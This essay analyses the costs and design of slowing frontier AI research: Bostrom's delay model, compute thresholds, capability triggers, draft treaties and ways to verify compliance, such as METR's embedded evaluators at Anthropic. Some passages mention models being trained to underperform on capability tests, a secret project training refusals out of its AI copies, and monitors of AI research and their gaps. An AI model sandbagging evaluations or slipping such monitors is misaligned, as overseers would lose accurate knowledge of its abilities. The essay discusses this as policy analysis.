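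Bostrom comes closest to asking whether to delay superintelligence itself. He counts only people alive now and assumes they would live another 40 years on average without it. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and they would live another 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it immediately and never launching it, launching increases life expectancy unless the chance of extinction is above 97%. If success would add only 20 years, that threshold falls to 33%.

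When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. The table gives some results.

| Initial risk | Risk falls by 1% of its level each year | By 10% | By 50% |
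|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extreme, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary.

The short delays depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by assuming that everyone has 40 years left on average and the same constant chance of dying, whether they are a child or a 90-year-old. But most people alive now will die decades from now, and fewer than 1% die each year. With Carlsmith's 0.75% in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 11 years instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged, but at 1% the formula still gives between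 eight and nine years. So even someone who cares only about people alive now could favour a long delay.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, since they can then test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Like Alexander's plan for a late pause, his would not slow core research much now, and it works only if developers can stop later.

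Bostrom said in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people, but he thinks the view deserves some weight. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should want superintelligence sooner than the young do, but Häggström, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, took humanity's long-term survival as the goal and was still surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational.

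These models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about the effect of waiting. Jones assumes it only postpones the gamble, Acemoglu and Lensman assume it reveals whether the technology is dangerous, and Bostrom assumes it makes the technology safer. The models also assume different benefits from success, from faster growth to 1,400 years of life. None of them separates core research from the use of AI, so we can't use them to estimate what would be lost by slowing research while people went on adopting existing AI.

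### Power, competition and scientific freedom

Besides delaying research, a slowdown could concentrate power. This is Carlsmith's biggest worry about international restraint. He worries less about domestic regulation, because a domestic regulator can be neutral. An aviation regulator, for example, can certify aircraft without building any, while rival manufacturers go on competing. Between countries there may be no neutral regulator. If an international body had to approve a new American model, its staff might need to see the developer's secrets, and the United States would fear that some staff would pass them to China.

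Governments could avoid that problem by merging their work into one project, or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on everyone else. Either arrangement would put the most powerful AI under a single authority, which might abuse it. A ban on finding better algorithms could also require intrusive surveillance, because small projects are easy to hide. Carlsmith finds such surveillance much scarier than monitoring chips.

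But racing can concentrate power too. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, explains that while progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays roughly a year behind. If AI begins to improve itself and progress accelerates sharply, the first laboratory to reach that point could end up the equivalent of many years ahead. A waiting period that prevented such a jump might keep power more evenly spread. Whether restraint concentrates power seems to depend more on who controls the AI than on how much research slows, so separate developers working under the same limit are much less worrying than one shared project.

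An agreement might also last too long. Bostrom imagines officials who keep postponing the launch of superintelligence. If each new group of officials is neither old nor very ill, they may have good personal reasons to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a tightly enforced global agreement would remove that competition. If the agreement exempted national security, research might move into military programmes, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight.

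The effect on ordinary competition depends on the rule. Licences and expensive audits favour companies that can afford them, and a freeze on new frontier models would protect today's leaders from challengers. Fewer rivals could mean higher prices and fewer independent attempts to solve the same problem. A limit that covered only the largest developers, like SB 27's, would give smaller ones a chance to catch up. This trades off against safety, since more competitors usually meant more danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

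Scientific freedom is hard to include in a break-even calculation because people value it for more than the discoveries it produces. A cap on compute would interfere with that freedom less than a ban like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under such a ban, a doctoral student could lose the right to pursue an idea, and outsiders could lose the ability to check whether the danger that justified the ban was real.

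Governments already restrict some research on chemical and biological weapons, so freedom of research is not absolute. But those restrictions cover work with a fairly specific harmful use. A ban on more efficient training methods would also cover ideas that make a hospital's model cheaper, so it would need a stronger justification.

### If the risk is too small or too uncertain

Some opponents of restraint accept this kind of calculation but think the danger is much too small to justify slower research. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping AI under control does not require solving alignment first and does not look particularly hard. They would rather build resilience, the ability to respond to harms as they appear, than try to predict and prevent them all. McBride and Thierer think continued American leadership in innovation will do more for safety than treaties.

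Another alternative is to make companies liable after they cause harm. In a model by the economist Joshua Gans (not the Gan of the racing models), this often works better than restricting them beforehand, because society learns what a technology does and doesn't give up useful work for fear of harms that never happen.

Liability works for harms that leave someone able to sue and a company able to pay, so it would do little about extinction. The claim that control is easy also looks weaker after the recent attack by a swarm of AI agents. METR found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. People still direct that research, but the speedup is a step towards the self-improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor say would make their view more likely to be wrong. Together, these points make it harder to treat the chance of a catastrophe as negligible, though they don't show that one is likely.

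Uncertainty about whether AI is dangerous does not settle whether a delay is worthwhile. Someone who is 90% sure that AI can't cause a catastrophe, but thinks the chance is 50% if it can, puts the overall risk at 5%. If a year's delay removes a tenth of any risk, it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 95% to 95.5%. That is too little if the delay also reduces the value of a good outcome by 1%, because the chance would have to reach about 96% to break even. It is more than enough if the reduction is 0.1%. Two people with the same doubts about the danger could therefore disagree about a delay because they give different weight to future generations.

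This person might also want to prepare for a slowdown without starting one. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments risk stifling innovation or locking in bad rules if they act too early, and may lose their chance if they act too late, so they should build the capacity to govern AI now. This preparation slows core research little, but governments need to decide in advance what evidence would make them act, or they may go on preparing indefinitely. Carlsmith similarly asks people who dismiss the danger what it would take to change their minds.

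### If slower progress is a benefit in itself

Other people would welcome slower progress for reasons besides the risk of losing control of AI. Institutions would have more time to prepare for AI-assisted biological attacks, mass unemployment or authoritarian uses of AI. Ord expects that if progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will reveal the dangers before it is too late and make an agreement between the United States and China more likely.

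Some of the lost benefits may also be smaller than they look. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in law and scientific research, competition can turn productivity gains into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit get a better AI, each may simply produce more documents, without benefiting anyone else. Society loses little when that kind of progress is delayed.

But under a rule on core research, both the benefits and the harms of existing models would continue. If law firms and hospitals can go on adopting them, so can fraudsters, and employers can go on replacing staff. Supporters of a slowdown can't claim that it would preserve nearly all the benefits and also stop most of the disruption. Slower research would spare people the further disruption that stronger models might bring. To deal with disruption from existing models, governments would need rules on how people use AI.

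Bostrom makes the stronger objection that the world without superintelligence isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and a pause would leave people facing the dangers of existing AI for longer without help from stronger systems. Slightly faster core research wouldn't prevent most of those deaths, because treatments take years to test and distribute. But if stronger AI eventually led to treatments for ageing, some people would die because of even a short delay.

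The losses from a delay would not fall evenly. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. Jones likewise finds that people with low incomes should accept more risk in exchange for growth, because a rise in consumption is worth more to them. Many poorer people might therefore reasonably reject a long delay that a rich country insisted on. The country could reduce their loss by using the spare compute to give them cheap access to existing models, but those models would not provide the extra centuries of life that Bostrom has in mind.

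## Writing rules that spare most research

How much work researchers lose to a rule depends heavily on its wording. Two rules could both aim to stop a company from building a dangerous model, but only one might require a university group to apply for permission. The drafters have to choose which projects the rule covers and when it starts and ends. They can also give researchers something in return for the work they lose.

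### Compute thresholds

Most proposals for an international agreement start with a rule that covers only training runs above a certain number of operations. This exempts small projects whatever their subject, and developers can work out in advance whether the rule will apply to them. But it also exempts dangerous work that takes little compute, including much of the search for better algorithms.

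*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the compute thresholds in laws and treaty proposals, which range over a factor of 100,000. The table converts these thresholds into time on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that this cluster would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations.

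| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Treaty proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 18 hours |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues, for approval and monitoring | 1 week |
| 10^23 | Treaty proposal by Tolga Bilge | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues, for a ban; proposal by Robert Trager and others | 2 years |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act; the campaign group PauseAI | 20 years |
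| 10^26 | President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked; California's vetoed SB 1047 | 200 years |

A rule with a threshold of 10^21 could apply to a university group on its first day of training, while one set at 10^25 would probably never apply to it. But what a rule requires above its threshold matters more than the threshold itself. Biden's order only required developers to report. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25.

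### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic progress lets developers build a more capable model without crossing the line. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep limiting the same capability, a regulator who started at 10^24 FLOP would have to use

threshold after t years = 10^24 / 3^t

After a little over four years, the threshold would be 10^22. By then, 16 H100s could do in a week what takes them two years with today's methods. The regulator could keep lowering the threshold according to the formula and end up supervising university groups, and eventually people with ordinary computers. Or it could leave the threshold alone and accept increasingly capable models below it.

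The draft treaty's limits on research would make the threshold last longer. If they slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, the same hundredfold fall would take about 11 years. But progress also comes in jumps that no one can predict when setting a schedule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, which is nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is far higher.

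As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold meant for a few leading companies will start to cover ordinary ones. A regulator who wants to supervise only the frontier should raise the threshold over time, while one who wants to prevent a particular dangerous capability should lower it.

Miotti and Wasil propose reviewing the threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute rules, suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Frequent revisions would keep the threshold up to date, but a student could start a project legally and find it restricted before finishing. A rule could avoid this by letting small projects continue under the threshold that applied when they began.

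### Exempting research by purpose or stage

The EU AI Act exempts research directly. Article 2(6) excludes AI specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service.

The word "sole" makes the first exemption narrow. A university that built a model for research and then licensed it to a company could no longer rely on the exemption. The second exemption depends on timing rather than purpose, so it covers a company's experiments as well as a student's. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it ends when the developer brings the AI to market. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, which may be well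 before release.

These exemptions spare nearly all core research. They may also exempt some of the work that worries safety researchers most, such as a company using a new model it keeps private to automate the development of the next one. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU, so a regulator might argue that such use ends the exemption, but American and Chinese developers could do this work in their own countries.

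### Lists of permitted work

Drafters can list subjects that stay open instead of exempting research in general. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would permit and encourage work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it did not advance general capabilities. Its technical body could also make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, some of which could exceed the 10^24 limit under supervision.

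A list like this protects the hospital with its tumour scans. It would also have protected U-Net, even though it was later used in image generators. Officials could hardly predict such uses, but they could ask researchers to report any method that turns out to work well outside its original field.

The draft also limits training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a list of approved techniques. This is much more restrictive than a list of banned techniques, because researchers could not test a new training algorithm at this scale until officials approved it. Scher and colleagues intend this, since an unfamiliar technique would show inspectors that someone had probably done forbidden research. A milder agreement could license trials of unlisted methods one at a time.

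### Triggers tied to capability

Governments can agree on a rule that takes effect later. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and acting only if they pass a set threshold. Companies would then get incentives to move resources into spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. Lifland and colleagues would start aggressive pacing roughly when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI.

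A trigger spares core research while the danger is hypothetical, but it also allows whatever developers build before anyone notices that they have crossed the line. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control how people use it, which is harder than preventing its training.

The trigger therefore has to be some distance below the dangerous level. If auditors test models every three months and governments need two months to respond, developers could make five months of progress after crossing the trigger. If AI then doubled the pace of research, they would make as much progress in those five months as they now make in ten, and a margin based on today's pace would be too small.

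Measuring capability is difficult too. Lifland and colleagues suggest using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, along with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. A company might train its model to do badly on the tests. Auditors could train a copy of the model on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

Even an honest score may show little about danger. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is much easier than helping an amateur make a weapon, so a trigger based on the easy test would stop research too soon. Righetti suggests tests that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether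 non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help. This would take longer, so the trigger would need an even larger margin.

### Deadlines, expiry and staged entry

A rule that requires a review before developers can proceed should specify what happens if the reviewer is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a US framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

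Suppose an agency can review ten models a quarter and receives fifteen. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a third of the models go out without a full review. If it counts as refusal, the backlog grows by five every quarter. Automatic approval makes sense for small experiments, where a mistake does little harm and waiting is a comparatively large burden, but much less sense for the largest training runs.

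Expiry dates can keep restrictions from outlasting their reasons. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could tighten thresholds or widen the research restrictions immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's initial members, the United States and China, would each have a veto, so either could let the change lapse. Under the wartime secrecy orders that Gross studied, by contrast, any one of four agencies could keep an order in force.

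The treaty's permanent limits have no such date. Scher and colleagues would lift them once certain conditions were met, which might include several years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods worked. A fixed date would give researchers more certainty, but every developer would also know when to have its chips ready.

Governments can also phase in a rule. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the expensive restrictions as political support grows. For the treaty's requirement to move chips into monitored facilities, their example covers data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would give small laboratories the most time to prepare, but it would also give people more time to hide chips, so Scher and colleagues have doubts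 about phasing in this part.

### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues combine several of these choices in what they call a conditional AI safety treaty. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and revise it as methods improved. Work below the threshold would remain free. Above it, the treaty would work as follows:

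1. Accredited auditors check the developer's security and risk management.
2. A safety institute or other public body tests the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings.
3. If the institutes conclude that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the developer's government must make sure that development pauses.

Under the conditional treaty, a developer can train a model of any size until an institute finds a reason to stop it. The ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues applies at 10^24 FLOP whether or not anyone has found a danger. A conditional rule therefore blocks much less research if most models turn out to be safe. The conditional treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it has no exemption for an international laboratory.

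The treaty's weak point is its rule for when to pause. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Many tests will not settle the question either way, and the UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. The treaty might stop nearly all frontier training if developers had to prove safety, but almost none if institutes had to prove danger. Negotiators would have to settle who must prove what, which risks are unacceptable, and how long an institute may take to decide.

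The treaty also does not restrict algorithmic research. That is good for universities, but it means the institutes would have to keep lowering the threshold to limit the same capability, which would gradually bring more research under audit.

### Joint safety projects and shared laboratories

An agreement could also offset some of the lost work by funding research that rivals would otherwise do separately or not at all. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines which projects the United States and China could safely share. It covers four areas of safety research and considers, among other things, whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information or give a rival the chance to do harm.

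Methods for verifying agreements and shared protocols for safe practice look more promising than joint tests of whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons, which are riskier because the tests themselves may contain security secrets. These projects would improve safety and might make later rules less burdensome. They would not replace much core research, since both governments would avoid the topics most likely to make models more capable.

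A shared laboratory could allow some frontier research to continue. Several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would let one international institution train models too large for anyone else. But such a laboratory would concentrate power and could make the same dangerous mistakes as a company, which is a good reason for the conditional treaty to hold it to the same rules.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes building a shared project in five phases. Governments would agree on a pilot, run it, increase investment according to the results, bring in the remaining projects, and only then make agreements with adversaries. The United States would lead the partnership, which would include its allies. This order lets governments find out whether the shared laboratory works before their own companies depend on it, but the race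 with China would continue through most of the plan.

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) argues that research on risks should come before regulation. He describes a cycle in which researchers identify the risks of a technology, regulators act on the findings, and the regulations fund research on the questions that remain. In American car safety, for example, accident reports inform crash tests, the tests expose bad designs, and regulators update their standards.

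Frazier wants an international body to do the research because national ones tend to lack money, expertise or independence. For example, the proposed US National AI Research Resource would have cost a little under $1 billion a year once running and supported about 2,300 projects. Even if all that money had reached researchers, each project would have received about $430,000 a year, less than the price of 16 H100s in 2025. Frazier doubts that countries could build an AI version of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and thinks a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which regularly reviews the state of the science, is more realistic.

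Such a panel would be cheap and would restrict nobody. But it would mostly assess other people's experiments, so it could not replace research that a rule had stopped. The *International AI Safety Report*, to which 33 countries contributed in January 2025, is already a version of this. Frazier's car example also shows the risk of waiting, since crash testing began only after decades of deaths. If AI research may soon be automated, governments probably can't finish the research before they regulate, but they could start both at once and revise the rules as they learn.

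### Plan A's open research

The AI Futures Project would go much further than sharing safety research. Its Plan A is a detailed scenario of what the American and Chinese governments should do. In its *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the plan's methods as slower research, more openness from AI laboratories, and power spread across more companies and countries.

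Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which existing companies would keep training models in monitored data centres. The two governments would limit AI capability and raise the limit at the same time and rate until the mid-2030s, when they would pause with AI at about the level of the best human experts. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on capability doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve, but it depends on tests that companies can't cheat.

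Plan A relies on "total research transparency" to decide what to allow. Almost everything a company's researchers could see, including code, model designs and experimental results, would be public, and outsiders could pay to run their own experiments. Model weights would stay secret. A university group that now learns about frontier methods months late, if at all, could work on them directly.

An evaluator at METR explains the attraction of open research on the blog Planned Obsolescence. When METR examined risks at several AI companies, it had to justify in advance each piece of information it wanted to publish. It sent questions and received answers that lawyers had checked, so it had little chance of discovering problems it hadn't thought to ask about. For months, only a handful of people at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. If the research were open, scientists anywhere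 could look for problems, and rival companies could point out violations as they happened.

The same evaluator says the plan would be very hard to achieve. Companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead. A more limited system based on outside auditors seems more likely, though the public would have to take more on trust.

The obvious objection is that publishing methods speeds everyone up, including countries outside the agreement and hidden projects inside it, which could read about a more efficient training method and use it at once. The AI Futures Project's rough guess is that two-thirds of algorithmic advances would leak under full transparency, compared with about a seventh if researchers worked in sealed facilities.

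Plan A argues that companies would look for fewer new methods if their rivals got them immediately. Gan's model of competing laboratories supports this, but only if everyone publishes straight away. In practice, the inventor of a method might still profit from using it first, and academics publish for reasons other than profit. Plan A therefore also needs direct limits on algorithmic research. Without them, openness could easily speed up core research and defeat the plan's purpose.

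### Reserving compute for published safety work

Lifland and colleagues want American companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on published safety research, which would create a narrower kind of openness. Companies would have to publish their code as well as their results. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it to make models more capable. If the work proved useful for safety, the government could raise the minimum to perhaps 25%.

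The duty to publish would discourage companies from using this compute to improve their models, because a company would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But if a company had to publish everything, it might keep its best models and methods out of the safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant. Companies could therefore withhold some code agreed on in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions, and the auditors would ensure the company still published any advance in capability.

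The objection to open research applies here too, on a smaller scale. In their modelling, Lifland and colleagues assume that a 25% safety share would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research. They allow only 5% for capability research, so the published safety work would double the effective amount. Other companies could also use it. If three equal companies each published that much without duplicating one another's work, each could draw on the equivalent of 20%, with 5% from its own capability research and 15% from the published work. Real projects would overlap a good deal, so the true figure would be lower, but a regulator should count published findings when deciding how much private research to allow.

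Lifland and colleagues consider an alternative in which the safety research stays inside the company. Auditors would check that it was really about safety and estimate how much it could improve the company's models. Less would leak to rivals and foreign developers, but auditors would have to make the difficult judgment that publication avoids. Universities would also learn nothing from the research.

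### One university laboratory and one company under two sets of rules

A hypothetical university laboratory has five researchers and 16 H100s. It is building a tumour-detection model with a hospital and has an idea for a training algorithm that might halve the compute language models need. It wants to test the algorithm on small models and then in a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take its chips about five weeks. Meanwhile, a frontier company is preparing a run of 10^26 FLOP.

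The strict rules in the table are those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The flexible rules combine the conditional treaty with a 5% minimum for published safety work. Scholefield and colleagues let the safety institutes set the threshold, so the table uses an assumed threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Project | Strict rules | Flexible rules |
|---|---|---|
| University: tumour model | Free to continue | Free to continue |
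| University: small tests of the algorithm | No approval for the runs, but officials could ban the research | Free to continue |
| University: five-week test | Illegal unless the algorithm joins the approved list | Free to continue |
| Company: 10^26 run | Illegal | Legal with audits, unless institutes find an unacceptable risk |
| Company: small experiments on new methods | Same as for the university | Free to continue |
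| Company: serving existing models | Legal on monitored chips | Free to continue |

Under the strict rules, the laboratory keeps its hospital project but probably loses its core research. It would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site even for the five-week run with approved methods. The company loses its next model and perhaps most of its work on methods, but can keep selling its existing models.

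The flexible rules place no burden on the laboratory, which gains access to the company's published safety research. If the company resembles Larsen and Dean's invented company and takes the whole 5% from capability research, that research falls from 64% to 59% of its compute. Greenblatt's exponents imply that its capability research would then slow by about 4%. Audits might slow the company further. Three tests that each halted training for two weeks would add six weeks to a six-month run, although the company could use the idle chips for experiments.

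But the flexible rules also let the laboratory publish an algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a dangerous model. After a few such discoveries, a developer could train such a model below 10^25 FLOP without an audit. If the institutes then lowered the threshold to 10^22, the laboratory's five-week test would need the same security checks and repeated testing as the company's largest run. The laboratory has only five people and would probably drop the test, unless the institutes also scaled these requirements to the size of the project.

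## Checking compliance at the least cost to legitimate research

Governments will keep to even a well-written rule only if they believe that others are doing the same. Verification means measures that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping to an agreement. Compliance is harder to verify in research than in large training runs, and the checks can burden people who have never broken a rule.

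### Why research is hard to see

Inspectors can check a limit on training runs largely by counting chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could record what its chips do and let inspectors check the records, to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run.

Suppose a centre with 100,000 H100s accounts for 99.9% of its chip-hours in a month. The missing 0.1% is 72,000 chip-hours, about a quarter of what a run of 10^24 FLOP would need, so inspectors could rule out a complete run in that month. But 72,000 chip-hours could run about 250 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each, and about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than 10^21 FLOP. A secret project could also avoid the centre, since eight H100s could finish one such experiment in a day and a half.

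Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search may find records of their work, but inspectors have to know whose files to read. That is easier for now because few people can advance the frontier. Scher points out that a secret project needs both experts and chips until AI can do the research, and only chips after that. AI systems doing the research would be easier to monitor than people in one respect, because reading everything an AI writes raises fewer legal and moral objections.

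### Eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with restrictions on research. Eight target covert projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five target declared chips, and three target the spread of methods and models. The table covers eight of the 28.

| Target | Mechanism | What inspectors learn | What a law-abiding researcher loses | Precedent |
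|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | That a secret project exists, and perhaps where | Very little, unless someone makes a false accusation | Awards from the US financial regulator |
| Covert projects | Short-notice inspections | What a building, its files and its computers contain | Privacy and working time, if inspectors choose the wrong laboratory | Chemical Weapons Convention |
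| Declared organisations | Resident auditors | What staff do from day to day | Some secrecy, and time spent answering questions | Inspectors at US nuclear plants |
| Declared organisations | Advance registration of projects | What a laboratory plans to do | Time before each project, and secrecy about ideas | Ethics boards and reviews of clinical trials |
| Declared organisations | Review before publication | Results and methods | Time, and sometimes the right to publish | US secrecy orders on patents |
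| Declared chips | Review of training code | Whether a run uses a new method | Secrecy about methods | No close one |
| Declared chips | Monitoring what AI systems read and write | Whether an AI system is doing forbidden research | Privacy in using AI | AI companies' own filters for misuse |
| Spread of methods | Securing methods and data | Nothing directly | Access to other people's results | US secrecy law on nuclear weapon designs |

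Of the ways to check compliance, whistleblowing burdens lawful researchers least, and governments could set up a programme for it quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the sanctions it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Insiders can reveal what other sources miss. In the 1990s, Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*).

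But whistleblowing depends on people who might talk. If each member of a secret project had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, a project of 100 people would have an 87% chance of exposure. For a project with five people and thousands of AI agents, the chance would be about 10%. Developers might train AI systems to refuse to break international agreements. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this was probably feasible for the systems of the time, given a few years' work, but might be extremely difficult for later ones. A secret project could also try to train the refusal out of its own copies.

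Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. No country has used this power, so there is little evidence of how well it works. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches for AI research. This would make it harder for a government to shield its own laboratories from searches, or for a foreign government to search whatever it liked.

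Advance registration could help some researchers. A doctoral student who registered a project and received clearance would no longer have to guess whether it was allowed. Registration also makes violations harder to excuse, because a forbidden project must then be either an official's mistake or a deliberate evasion. But officials would have to predict where the research might lead, and the student would have to show an untested idea to inspectors, some of whom might come from a rival country.

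Review before publication would change daily work more. Many computer scientists develop their code in public, so those in restricted fields would have to work privately until a reviewer approved the results. Automated reviewers could shorten the wait.

Unlike the other measures, reviewing the code for large training runs could reveal an undeclared method that a covert project had developed on a few hidden chips, because the project would want a large, monitored cluster to get the full benefit. But reviewers could do nothing about a run in a data centre they didn't know about. Hidden chips are a bigger problem for monitoring AI systems, because running an AI researcher takes relatively few chips. Inspectors would have to monitor almost all chips to be confident that no AI was doing forbidden research.

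Some proposals would also involve monitoring people. *Article IX* of a draft treaty similar to the one by Scher and colleagues suggests interviewing researchers and tracking their employment and whereabouts. This could apply to those who had worked on restricted topics before the ban and those now working in neighbouring fields, so officials might track a university researcher who had never broken a rule. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

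### Evaluators inside the company

Resident auditors are the mechanism AI companies have come closest to trying. In September 2026 Amodei called embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see more than the public does and publish their conclusions.

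EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment and workspace but could still require redactions. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company could not veto METR's conclusions. METR confirmed both accounts when it freely published its main conclusions and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence behind them.

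The access produced a finding that outsiders could not have reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

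The burden on Anthropic's researchers seems to have been light. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's 11-week assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. If each of the roughly 15 interviews took one employee two hours, the total was less than one working week. A resident auditor would burden a university group of five much more.

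The assessment was less reassuring as a test of enforcement. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. A regulator enforcing a cap on research compute would need that breakdown.

Before the assessment finished, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued that METR lacked independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The dropped check supports the point about authority. The evidence on independence is mixed. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. One member of its assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions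 might affect its future access to companies.

An inspector with legal powers doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the operators cannot ask them to leave. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

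### When openness threatens security

Inspectors from a rival country would pose a harder problem than METR does. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring that can detect cheating often exposes other secrets too. An agreement has to give the inspecting side enough transparency and the inspected side enough security, and sometimes no level of inspection provides both.

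In their model, one country might secretly build a weapon while another monitors it. If we leave out the cost of the secret programme, the first country will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

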